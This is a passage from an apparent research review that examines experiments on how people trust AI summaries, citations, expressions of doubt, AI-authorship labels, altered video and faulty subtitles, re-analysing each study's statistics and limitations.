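*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that people were more inclined to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, the study had 70 participants and used reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions. Participants said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading the original reviews and in 84% after reading the summaries.

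The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, and 84% is about 62% more than 52%. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If each person had made only one decision and the two groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 11 to 53 percentage points.

The Live Science headline also mentions a "60% hallucination rate", which comes from a separate task, not from the product-review summaries. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes this task. The researchers gave models descriptions of real news events and falsified versions of them, and asked whether each was true. Many of the events had happened after the models' training data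 ended, so the models had no way to know. The earlier version reports a hallucination rate of 57% for these later events. This rate doesn't measure how often a model invents claims when it is given a review to summarize.

The figures on summaries are lower. The earlier version reports that, on average, 22% of summaries changed the source's overall sentiment, for example from neutral to negative. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, classified each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. For three of the four models, the rate for product reviews was around 15%, and the most common change was from positive to neutral.

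This is puzzling, because toning down positive reviews should make people less likely to buy. The final paper tested more models, and its summaries may have shifted sentiment in the other direction. A summary might also encourage a purchase without changing the overall sentiment. For example, a long review might mention a weak battery, a confusing manual and an awkward return, while its summary mentions only the battery. A classifier could label both as positive, even though the summary gives a buyer fewer reasons to hesitate.

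Willingness to buy also differs from trust, because it depends on what people think of the product as well as on whether they believe the summary. Someone who trusts a faithful summary of a glowing review should want the product. To show over-reliance, the researchers would need to find that people chose products the original reviewers had warned against, or that the summaries that changed a review's sentiment were the ones that changed decisions.

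### Testing fidelity and trust together

Of these studies, only Ghafouri and Ferrara's provides both ratings of trust and some measure of what happened to the same texts:

| Study | What the researchers measured in the text | What they measured in readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ghafouri and Ferrara, library article | Surviving details, similarity | Recall, sufficiency, support for the project |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara, sweetener texts | Assertiveness | Trust, credibility, intentions |
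| Peters and Chin-Yee | Breadth of conclusions | Nothing |
| Markowitz | Simplicity of wording | Trust in the author, comprehension |
| Alessa, Somane and colleagues | Changes in sentiment and emphasis | Intention to buy |

Even for the sweetener texts, assertiveness is only one part of fidelity. The relayed version of the hedged text included an invented research finding, which would not necessarily have affected the score.

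SummEdits, a collection of summaries whose faithful and unfaithful versions differ by only a few words, is suitable material for a better test. Xie and Ni (2026) used it in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* to test an automatic method of correcting errors. The people who assessed credibility for them had backgrounds in journalism and information science, but it is usually ordinary readers who have to rely on a summary alone.

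An experimenter could show readers one version from each pair, without the source, and ask how much they trust it. Both versions would have almost the same length, tone and polish, so any difference in average trust would have to come from the few words that changed the meaning. If the error were a wrong date or a swapped name in an unfamiliar story, readers would have no way to detect it and should trust both versions about equally.

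## Experiments that change the presentation of a message

These experiments keep the meaning of a message and change its presentation, such as its length, its place on the page, a citation or a label naming its author. If trust then differs between two groups of readers, fidelity can't be the reason, because both groups received equally faithful text. The relayed sweetener texts in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments gained credibility, but they don't allow this inference because the model had changed their claims as well as their tone.

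An experiment that changes only a message's presentation can show that presentation affects trust, but not that fidelity has no effect. A reader might raise her trust rating by half a point for a citation and still lower it by three points for a mistake she notices. If the meaning also changes, the experiment doesn't show that presentation caused the difference in trust. Keeping the meaning fixed is hard, because an explanation adds its own claims, and a summary placed above a list of search results repeats some of their content and leaves out the rest.

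### Citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had about 300 people each ask a chatbot on a website ten questions of their own choosing. GPT-4 wrote the answers, the site cut them to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one citation or five. Some participants' citations linked to web pages that Google had returned for the answer, while others' were random links taken from other people's questions.

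Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The effect was small, as the reported statistics imply that the number of citations accounted for about 0.7% of the variance in ratings. If one and five citations had the same effect, adding citations raised the average rating by roughly 0.4 points, from 7.73 for answers without them.

The estimate is also less certain than it looks, because the test treated some 3,040 ratings as independent, although each participant supplied ten of them and some people presumably rate everything highly. If consistent differences between people accounted for more than about a quarter of the variance, a test that allowed for them would probably not find a significant effect. But the effect is probably real, because *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports the same pattern from a larger, preregistered experiment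 with a sample representative of the US population. In that experiment, links and citations raised trust in AI search even when they were incorrect or invented.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. This difference is puzzling because the citations appeared as bracketed numbers, so random and relevant ones looked the same unless participants hovered over them to see where they led. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%.

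Answers whose random links participants checked averaged 7.55, perhaps 0.6 points below a typical answer with citations. If a tenth of the answers lost 0.6 points, the overall average would fall by only 0.06. One bad link may also have made participants doubt later answers, as 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. Or the people who received random links may have been a little less trusting to begin with.

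Participants tended to give lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The researchers didn't assign anyone to check, so this is only a correlation. They were testing the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. On this view, doubt leads to the check. But the same correlation would appear if participants checked first and then trusted the answer less because the link disappointed them. The checks were also very shallow, since the mouse revealed only a web address. A participant could discover that an answer about the Moon cited an unrelated site, but not whether a relevant page supported the answer.

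The groups saw the same content only on average, because participants asked different questions. They trusted answers to factual questions more than other answers, but random assignment should have spread the factual questions fairly evenly across groups. GPT-4 wrote each answer before the site added any links, so the citations can't have changed the wording. Adding them did cause a short delay while the site searched, which some participants may have taken as a sign of extra work.

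### Length and expressions of doubt

When a language model chooses among possible answers, it gives each one a probability, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of the model's confidence the text conveys to readers. They had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answer trivia questions. Participants read each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The two main rounds of experiments had a total of 301 participants.

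With the models' ordinary explanations, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Discrimination (AUC) | Model's own confidence | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

An AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, close to the 0.4 from the pooled studies of AI advice. The models' own confidence corresponds to a d′ of about 1. Their confidence scores therefore contained useful information about likely errors that readers could not get from the text.

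Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because the researchers chose questions with a roughly even spread of model confidence, from low to high. Questions with very low confidence were rare in the full exam set. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions correctly, so someone who expected their usual accuracy would have been too optimistic. The choice of questions can't explain the weak discrimination in the same way, because AUC doesn't depend on what share of the answers are right.

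In the second round, Steyvers and colleagues kept the answers and varied the explanations. Each explanation opened with words such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and gave long reasons, short reasons or none. Long explanations were about three or four times the length of short ones. Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident when the model gave no reasons. But the reasons didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with nine-word explanations that gave no reasons.

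In this experiment, the arguments changed even though the answers stayed the same. One question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the model's correct answer was their velocity. When instructed to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which makes no sense if they are stuck together. A participant who lowered her estimate may have been responding to this bad argument as well as to the words "not sure". It is also reasonable to have more confidence in a claim that comes with reasons, but participants' confidence apparently rose about as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

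Expressions of doubt strongly affected participants' confidence. For all three models, participants were least confident after "not sure", more confident after "somewhat sure", and most confident after "sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's real confidence, so the phrases could not help participants judge the answers. This may be why participants were worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than with ordinary explanations.

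When the researchers then kept only the ratings for which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. This is a simulation, because no participant used a system whose expressions of doubt were reliable throughout. People might learn to use such a system well, or they might get tired of the hedging and ignore it. Expressions of doubt may also encourage people to check answers. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) reports a pilot with only six people, who opened the sources for 30% of answers without "I'm not sure" and 70% of answers with it added.

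Matching the phrases to the model's confidence helped participants know which answers were doubtful, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They were in much the same position as the museum visitors who doubted a translation but couldn't read the Spanish.

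These experiments used answers to questions, not relayed messages, and the results don't all carry over equally well. The result about hidden confidence probably does, because speech recognisers and translation models also assign probabilities to the words they choose, and these don't appear in the finished caption or translation. The result about length is less certain to apply, because a longer summary may keep more of the source, in which case length could be a good cue for trust.

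Expressions of doubt are the hardest to transfer to relayed messages. If a translation program marks an uncertain translation by writing "the meeting may be on Tuesday", the reader will think the sender is unsure of the date. Because a relayed message already contains the sender's own doubts, the program would have to show uncertainty about the translation somewhere outside the message.

Extra material doesn't always raise trust. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users a post with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant either only summarised the post or also tagged its topic and checked its facts, with or without a brief rationale. The post and its comments were the same in every condition. Participants noticed the extra functions, but neither these nor the rationale reliably changed their view of the assistant's ability, integrity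 or benevolence. With about 135 people in each group compared, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as that of the citations.

### Summaries among other material

People often see an AI summary next to the material it summarises, so its position may matter as well as its wording. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the twelve results on each page, four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. A control group saw only the results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

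Compared with the control group, participants given a summary moved towards its side by about 0.4 points on a six-point attitude scale. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by about a third of a point each. For summaries of benefits, the effects on these two measures were too small to distinguish from chance.

The summaries added no facts to the page but changed its balance. The summary of raw milk's benefits mentioned digestion, allergies and the immune system but left out the *E. coli* and *Salmonella* that appeared in the other results, so it was not a faithful summary of the page. The comparison with the control group therefore doesn't isolate the effect of presentation. It does show that an unfaithful summary can influence people even when the source is on the same screen, although participants couldn't click on the results and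 typically spent less than five minutes on the whole study.

The comparison between the top and the middle of the page better isolates the effect of position, because the wording was the same in both places. Summaries at the top had a somewhat larger effect on attitudes. The difference was clearest for harms, where moving the summary to the top lowered attitudes by a further quarter of a point. Position had no reliable effect on intentions or policy support, and no detectable effect on how much participants said they trusted the summary to be accurate (*p* = 0.94).

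Trust in AI still seems to matter. Participants who said they trusted AI in general moved further towards the summary on several measures. But they were asked about trust after seeing the page, so being persuaded may have raised their trust.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared how AI summaries influenced people with what those people said about the summaries. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some rubbish bags for a friend. Participants first read the seller's description of each product. They then read an AI summary of customer reviews, based on a real Amazon summary, and four of the reviews, in either order. At each stage, they rated from 1 to 5 how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

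The researchers edited the summaries by hand so that each product had a positive and a negative version, and a participant might read a positive summary followed by four negative reviews. Both the meaning of the summary and its fidelity to the displayed reviews therefore varied. Only the comparison between the two orders used the same texts.

On average, ratings moved about 0.6 points towards the summary's verdict. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants mostly sided with the reviews. One explained, "I listen to people over AI." Summaries had much more influence when shown before the reviews than after them, while reviews had about the same influence in either position.

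After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but the summary changed their rating more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases. Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance", meaning that information influenced participants even though they said they had discounted it.

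They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the gap may be partly an effect of the rating scale. Suppose someone feels neutral about a camera and rates it 3. She raises her rating to 5 after reading a glowing summary, and glowing reviews can't raise it further because 5 is the top of the scale. By the study's measure, the summary had an influence of 2 and the reviews had none. She could still truthfully rank the reviews as more helpful, because they gave her a reason to believe the summary. A low rank also means only that she found the summary less helpful than something else, not that she found it unhelpful or distrusted it. In about two-thirds of cases, participants did give the higher rank to the source that had changed their rating more.

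### Why influence matters for trust questionnaires

Even with these reservations, both experiments raise a problem for measuring trust with a questionnaire, which records an attitude that people can report. A summary can change people's opinions even if they never decide that it is dependable. It can give them a starting point, repeat a claim or leave out a fact that would have made them hesitate. Someone could honestly report little trust in AI summaries and still come away from one with a better opinion of raw milk.

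Two versions of a message may receive the same trust ratings even if one had more effect on what readers believe. Readers who give low ratings may also still be misled by errors. A person who says she distrusts machine translation could have read the English version of Siddaramaiah's post and believed that he had died.

Questionnaires are still a reasonable way to measure trust. But to find out whether an unfaithful message misleads people, a researcher also has to ask what they believe about its subject and compare their answers with those of people who read a faithful version. Unfaithful messages may mislead people more when they are relayed from someone else than when they are product summaries. Everyone in the shopping experiment read some reviews, which could correct a misleading summary, but someone who can't read the original of a translated post has nothing to check the translation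 against.

### Beliefs about who wrote a text

Readers may also judge a text by who they think wrote it. For *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with machine-learning experience, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. The participants read abstracts of machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, an edit of it by a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B), and one the model wrote from the full paper. One group knew which version they were reading, and a group of 33 had to guess.

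The guesses were right in 35 of 98 cases, or 36%, where pure guessing would give 33%:

| Actual author | Guessed human | Guessed human, edited by AI | Guessed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 15 | 3 |
| Human, edited by AI | 11 | 18 | 4 |
| AI | 20 | 10 | 3 |

Participants weren't good at telling whether AI had been involved. They thought it was involved in 53% of the abstracts where it had been, and in 56% of those where it had not. They still reported moderate confidence in their guesses. One participant attributed an AI-written abstract to "a well educated researcher", and another blamed a language model for complicated phrases that a human had written.

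Akpinar and colleagues conclude that these mistaken beliefs shaped participants' evaluations. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants rated abstracts they believed to be human-written significantly above neutral for being engaging (0.51) and concise (0.78). Their ratings of abstracts they believed to be AI-written (0.43 and 0.56) were not significantly above neutral.

This is weak evidence of a difference. The tests compared each group of abstracts with neutral, not with each other, and participants attributed only 10 abstracts entirely to AI, against 45 to humans. With only 10, an average similar to that of the human group can easily fail to reach significance. The abstracts attributed to AI scored slightly higher on clarity. The content also varied, because participants attached different beliefs about authorship to different abstracts. The researchers acknowledge that people may have decided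 a text was human because they liked it. Trust didn't vary significantly with believed authorship.

There is better evidence in the comparison between the two groups, because the researchers assigned people to them at random and drew the abstracts from the same set. When participants chose their favourite of the three versions of an abstract, those who knew the authorship chose the AI-edited one 55% of the time. Those who did not know had no significant preference. Trust ratings also differed between the groups:

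| Average trust, −2 to 2 | Authorship hidden | Authorship shown |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues say that disclosure raised trust even in fully AI-written abstracts, but average trust in those abstracts rose by only 0.03. That was enough to make it significantly different from neutral. Trust rose more for texts with a human author. The result may not apply to other readers, because most of the participants worked in a field that increasingly expects authors to disclose their use of AI, and several earlier studies found that disclosure lowers trust.

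### When surface cues are reasonable

It is tempting to conclude from these experiments that people who use surface cues are being careless. But a cue that usually goes with accuracy is worth using, especially when the reader can't check the message itself. How useful it is depends on how much more often it appears in faithful messages than in unfaithful ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{unfaithful})}$$

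Suppose 80% of a translator's messages are faithful, so the odds are 4 to 1. If 90% of the faithful messages read smoothly but only 30% of the unfaithful ones do, smooth prose multiplies the odds by three, to 12 to 1. A smooth message then has a 92% chance of being faithful, and a clumsy one has a 36% chance. Someone who accepted every smooth message and rejected the rest would have a d′ of about 1.8, far better than most people manage in experiments.

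Older translation systems, such as those that translated the TED talks in Martindale and colleagues' study, were somewhat like this. If an update made every message read smoothly but left 20% of them unfaithful, the same reader following the same rule would accept every message, and her d′ would fall to zero.

Citations can lose their value in the same way. A human author has to find a source before citing it and risks her reputation if a reader discovers she invented it, so citations are a reasonable sign of care even for readers who never check them. A language model can produce a reference as easily as any other text. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. The invented ones often combined real authors with made-up titles, so they looked plausible.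 Better models have not removed the problem. *GhostCite* (2026) checked 331,809 references from language models and found about half invalid.

A system that searches for documents before it answers can cite pages that exist. But *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that people usually assume, without evidence, that a cited document influenced the statement it accompanies. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, the cited pages had no influence on the answer, because the site searched for links only after GPT-4 had finished writing. A linked page may still support the answer, but the reader has to open it to find out.

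Not opening a cited source can also be sensible. If one cited answer in twenty is wrong and acting on a wrong answer wastes an hour, checking saves at most three minutes per answer on average, so it isn't worth doing if it takes longer. For instructions about medicines, where a mistake can do far more harm than wasting an hour, the same error rate would justify much more checking.

Training may also make popular cues less reliable. Developers train language models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this could be one reason why models write explanations that are more convincing than they should be. If so, training encourages detail whether or not the answer is right, which makes detail a weaker sign of accuracy. Readers can't see this from the text, because a detailed explanation looks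 the same as it did when detail was a better guide.

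## Experiments on trust in the person whose message passed through AI

A polished, detailed message also gives its reader an impression of the sender. The reader of a relayed message may therefore trust or distrust both the sender and the AI system that altered it. Someone who believed the false announcement of Siddaramaiah's death and later learned the truth could lose trust in Meta's translator. If they didn't know that software had translated the post, they could lose trust in the chief minister's office instead.

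Trust in the sender and trust in the AI can move in opposite directions. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), participants chatted with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers and steered each conversation towards agreement or disagreement. Some participants used a standard messaging app, and others used Google Allo, which suggested ready-made "smart replies". Participants reported more trust in their partner when the app offered these replies. When a conversation ended badly, they held the AI partly responsible and blamed the partner less. This reverses the original meaning of "moral crumple zone", which described human operators who take the blame when an automated system fails. Blaming an AI isn't quite the same as distrusting it, but a sender can benefit when the AI gets the blame.

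### AI labels on human-written messages

Much of the later work builds on *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019), in which people rated the trustworthiness of ten Airbnb hosts from their profiles. Humans had written all ten profiles. The researchers told one group this and told the other that an AI system had generated the profiles from information the hosts supplied. The second group also watched a ten-second video of the supposed system at work.

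The average rating was 66.64 out of 100 in both groups. With 389 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends at most about four points either way, so believing that AI had written every profile had little or no effect on the average rating.

In two further experiments, Jakesch and colleagues told participants that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the rest. Participants now gave lower ratings to hosts whose profiles were labeled as AI-written or seemed so to them. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect, after the androids in *Blade Runner*. The result for labels is stronger evidence, because participants may suspect AI only after taking a dislike to a profile. The study of believed authorship of research abstracts had the same problem.

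One explanation for the difference is that AI use doesn't distinguish one host from another if every host uses it. When only some do, a host who let the software write her profile appears to have made less effort than those who wrote their own.

Liu, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?*, found that AI involvement lowered trust even when participants were told the same thing about every email they read. The researchers wrote 12 emails and showed them to three groups of 49 people. One group was told that the sender had written the emails, another that the sender had used a smart auto-complete system, and the third that an advanced AI system had written them on the sender's behalf. Average trust in the sender was 4.02, 3.68 and 3.51 out of 5, respectively. The paper's breakdown by type of email implies averages of 3.97, 3.81 and 3.67, which fit its overall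 average better, so the drop from the first group to the third may be closer to 0.3 points than 0.5.

Each participant saw only one kind of label, as in the first Airbnb experiment, so the effect should not have appeared if it required a mix of labels. Perhaps participants compared the emails with those in their own inboxes, which they assumed people had written. People may also expect a friend to write her own condolences but not mind if a host gets help writing what is in effect an advertisement. The result may also be due to chance, since the analysis appears to have treated 1,764 ratings from 147 people as independent.

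The drop was largest for condolences on the death of a pet, from 4.59 to 4.18. Even with the AI label, these emails scored higher than human-written product enquiries (3.40), but the two scores aren't really comparable because the "trust" questions differed. One of the three questions was whether the customer would buy the product for the enquiries, and whether the sender understood the friend's loss for the condolences.

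Liu and colleagues also interviewed ten students, who mostly explained their ratings by the content and tone of the emails. One said they "totally forgot" that a system had supposedly helped. But all ten said using an autonomous AI tool for highly personal emails would be inappropriate. People may object strongly to AI use in principle but barely think about it while reading a message that sounds human.

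### Thanks, apologies, brags and blame

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI label makes a message weaker evidence of the sender's character. People normally infer that someone who sends a thank-you note is warm and that someone who boasts is cold, and a label should weaken both inferences. If people simply disliked AI use, a label would instead make the sender seem less warm whatever the message.

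In their first experiment, 119 participants imagined receiving an apology or a message of blame from a friend called John. They rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write that way (*w*), and how likely a cold person would be to do so (*c*). The researchers then calculated

$$V = \frac{w}{w + c}$$

A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help the reader tell a warm sender from a cold one. The apology scored 0.75 without a label and 0.50 with one. If the ratings behaved like probabilities, the unlabelled apology would triple the odds that John was warm, and the labelled one would leave them unchanged. The blaming message's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, as predicted, but this change was not statistically significant.

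A second experiment, with 280 participants, added thanks and brags and measured John's warmth directly:

| Average warmth, 1 to 7 | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

John's warmth rating fell by about a point for thanks and apologies but didn't fall for brags and blame. The small gains for brags and blame could easily be due to chance, since their 95% intervals run from a loss of 0.3 or 0.4 points to a gain of 0.7 or 0.8. Those intervals rule out a loss as large as the one for thanks. The results are good evidence against a uniform penalty on warmth, but they don't establish that a label makes an unpleasant message look kinder.

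Labels also lowered John's perceived competence, from 4.70 to 4.09 across all the messages. When Khadpe and colleagues asked why John had used AI, about half of the reasons participants gave were that he needed help finding the words, and very few concerned bad character. A sender could therefore lose trust on a scale that includes ability, even when perceived warmth doesn't change.

The account fits the first Airbnb experiment less well. If AI authorship makes a text less informative about a person, it should have lowered trust in appealing profiles and raised it in unappealing ones. Instead, each profile got almost the same rating in both groups, although the five more appealing ones averaged 75.4 and the other five 57.8. Participants may have thought the AI only put the host's own facts into words, and so still treated the profile as informative about the host.

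Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, describe an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found apologies less sincere when the sender had used AI. The effect was weaker when the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. This difference is important for relayed messages, because a caption or a translation starts from something the sender chose to say.

### Partial help from AI

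*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) also separated partial AI help from full AI authorship. Each of 547 participants read either a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work, supposedly from someone called JT. They were then told that JT had written it alone, had used an AI tool to refine and present his thoughts, or had left the writing entirely to the tool.

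| Average trust in JT, 1 to 7 | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

The middle row is the closest to a relayed message, because in the bottom row there was no original for the AI to alter. JT lost about 0.8 points for getting help with a post, but the difference for the email was not significant (*p* = 0.72). The data are still compatible with a loss of up to about 0.4 points for the email. The email and the post were also worded differently, so the setting may not be the only reason for the contrast.

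Participants thought it was important for people to disclose AI help (5.40 out of 7). They predicted that a disclosure would leave their view of a text about the same or slightly better, but those who read that AI had helped with the post rated JT lower. Sahebi and colleagues point out that this gives senders a reason not to disclose AI use, even though readers want to know.

Diamond (2024), in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, found that an AI label had no significant effect on how readers rated text messages. The 26 participants, mostly students of science and technology, each rated 18 messages for tone, clarity and how well the writer conveyed their intent. Messages with an AI label scored 0.06 to 0.33 points out of 10 lower than messages labelled as written without AI help. The title overstates the result, because the study was small and the confidence interval for clarity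 includes a drop of more than 0.8 points. Diamond didn't measure trust, and readers probably have little reason to care who wrote a message asking for a film recommendation.

### Messages without a label

Senders rarely disclose using AI, so how readers react without a label may matter more in practice. Zhu and Molnar showed 647 Americans an email from "Alex", who was thanking a friend, applying for a job as a nanny or data analyst, or giving a colleague feedback. ChatGPT had written all the emails. One group was told nothing about who wrote the email, and the others were told that Alex had written it, that Alex had sent AI-generated text unchanged, or that either was possible.

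Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including trustworthiness and sincerity, and the researchers combined the ratings into a standardised score:

| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about authorship | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

Participants who believed Alex had written every word judged Alex far more favourably than those who knew AI had written the message, by about 1.7 standard deviations. But participants who heard nothing about authorship judged Alex as favourably as the first group.

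Zhu and Molnar estimated how much suspicion these scores imply by treating an uncertain reader's impression as a weighted average. If *p* is the probability she gives to AI authorship, then

$$I_{\text{uncertain}} = (1 - p)\,I_{\text{human}} + p\,I_{\text{AI}}$$

The scores in the table give *p* = (0.39 − 0.13)/(0.39 + 0.94), or about 20%. For participants who heard nothing about authorship, the estimate of *p* is about zero, and the 95% interval for their difference from the human-written group implies that *p* is no more than about 6%.

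Zhu and Molnar consider both groups too generous to Alex, because 46% of participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But someone who did this once may have written all their other messages without a chatbot, and editing a message with one is different from sending generated text unchanged. One in five could even be too high for ordinary email. The criticism is fairer for readers who apparently didn't consider AI.

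Molnar described the published study in The Conversation. It included two experiments and more than 1,300 participants. People who used AI at least every other day penalised disclosed AI use slightly less than others did. When nobody mentioned AI, they were no more suspicious than others, so knowing from experience how easily a chatbot can write a heartfelt email apparently didn't make them wonder whether someone else had used one.

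People do report suspecting AI use when researchers ask about it. In three experiments, *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) asked people to judge press releases by fictional freelance writers and say whether they thought each writer had used AI. Participants gave suspected writers lower marks for quality and were less inclined to hire them. Here too, poor writing may have caused both the suspicion and the low marks. Asking about AI may also have made participants suspicious when an ordinary client wouldn't have been.

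### Trust games and altered video

These experiments mostly asked participants for opinions of imaginary people, with nothing at stake. *Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* reports two online studies, with 1,637 participants in total, that used a trust game with real money. Before the game, some participants could write a message to win the other player's trust, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers varied whether the recipient learned about the AI and whether the writer expected this disclosure. Because the money goes to a person, these games avoid the question of whether an AI values money.

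AI help had little or no effect on trust in the writer, even when recipients knew about it. Writers who used it finished sooner, so they gained more trust per unit of writing time. This increase reflects the time saved rather than greater trust, because the ratio rises whenever people write faster and trust stays the same.

The results may differ from those for thanks and apologies more because of the situation than because money was involved. Anyone in a trust game can promise to return a fair share without intending to, so a human-written promise may be little better as evidence than an AI-written one. An apology is a more useful sign of character if it took some effort. This would fit the idea that labels weaken a message as evidence, since labeling a promise would have little effect if it was already weak evidence.

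*Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) tested trust in a speaker and belief in what the speaker said. Each of 2,000 participants watched six clips, about 40 seconds long, of people telling true or invented stories about someone they knew. Some clips were unaltered. In others, Microsoft Teams had either smoothed the speaker's skin, adjusted the lighting and replaced the background, or turned the speaker into an animated avatar. Participants earned a $2 bonus if they classified at least five clips correctly.

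| | Original | Retouched | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust in the speaker, 0 to 1** | | | |
| Participant saw one type of video | 0.510 | 0.504 | 0.485 |
| Participant saw all three types | 0.499 | 0.477 | 0.419 |
| **Correct judgements of truth or lie** | | | |
| Participant saw one type of video | 52.3% | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| Participant saw all three types | 54.1% | 52.2% | 53.4% |

Avatars reduced trust slightly when participants saw only avatars, and about three times as much when they also saw real faces. This resembles the Replicant Effect, except that trust also fell slightly when avatars and real faces weren't mixed. The largest drop, 0.08, is about a third of a step on the original five-point scale. Participants may also have disliked the avatars' cartoonish appearance more than the use of AI. The experiment couldn't separate the two because it included no avatars made without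 AI.

Participants believed people with avatars about as often as people with real faces. In every condition, they judged between 57% and 62% of the stories to be true, although half were lies. This illustrates the difference between trust and reliance, since participants accepted statements from speakers they found less trustworthy.

The steady accuracy is less informative, because participants could hardly tell truth from lies even in the original videos, where their sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.1 to 0.2. An avatar that removed every useful facial cue could lower accuracy by only two to four percentage points, to chance level, and Navajas Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reliably detect a change of one or two points. Participants did judge avatars differently, relying less on gaze and more on the voice and the story. Their confidence fell only when they saw a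 mixture of videos.

### Subtitle errors and the speaker

Unlike the experiments above, *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) introduced errors into the sender's words. Each of 207 participants watched two one-minute clips of TED talks from India, one with accurate subtitles and one with faulty subtitles. The faulty subtitles came from Google Meet, which had the highest average word error rate (31%) of the services the researchers tested. The researchers also used AI to give each speaker an American or an Indian accent, so that they could vary the accent without changing the speaker.

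| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Speaker, Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Content, American accent | 4.26 | 3.80 |
| Content, Indian accent | 4.21 | 3.87 |

The speaker rating combined how clearly the speaker talked and how knowledgeable he seemed, and both fell when the subtitles were wrong. The researchers checked that participants had the sound on, so they could hear that the speaker hadn't made the errors. Participants still rated him about half a point lower, although he had no control over the subtitles.

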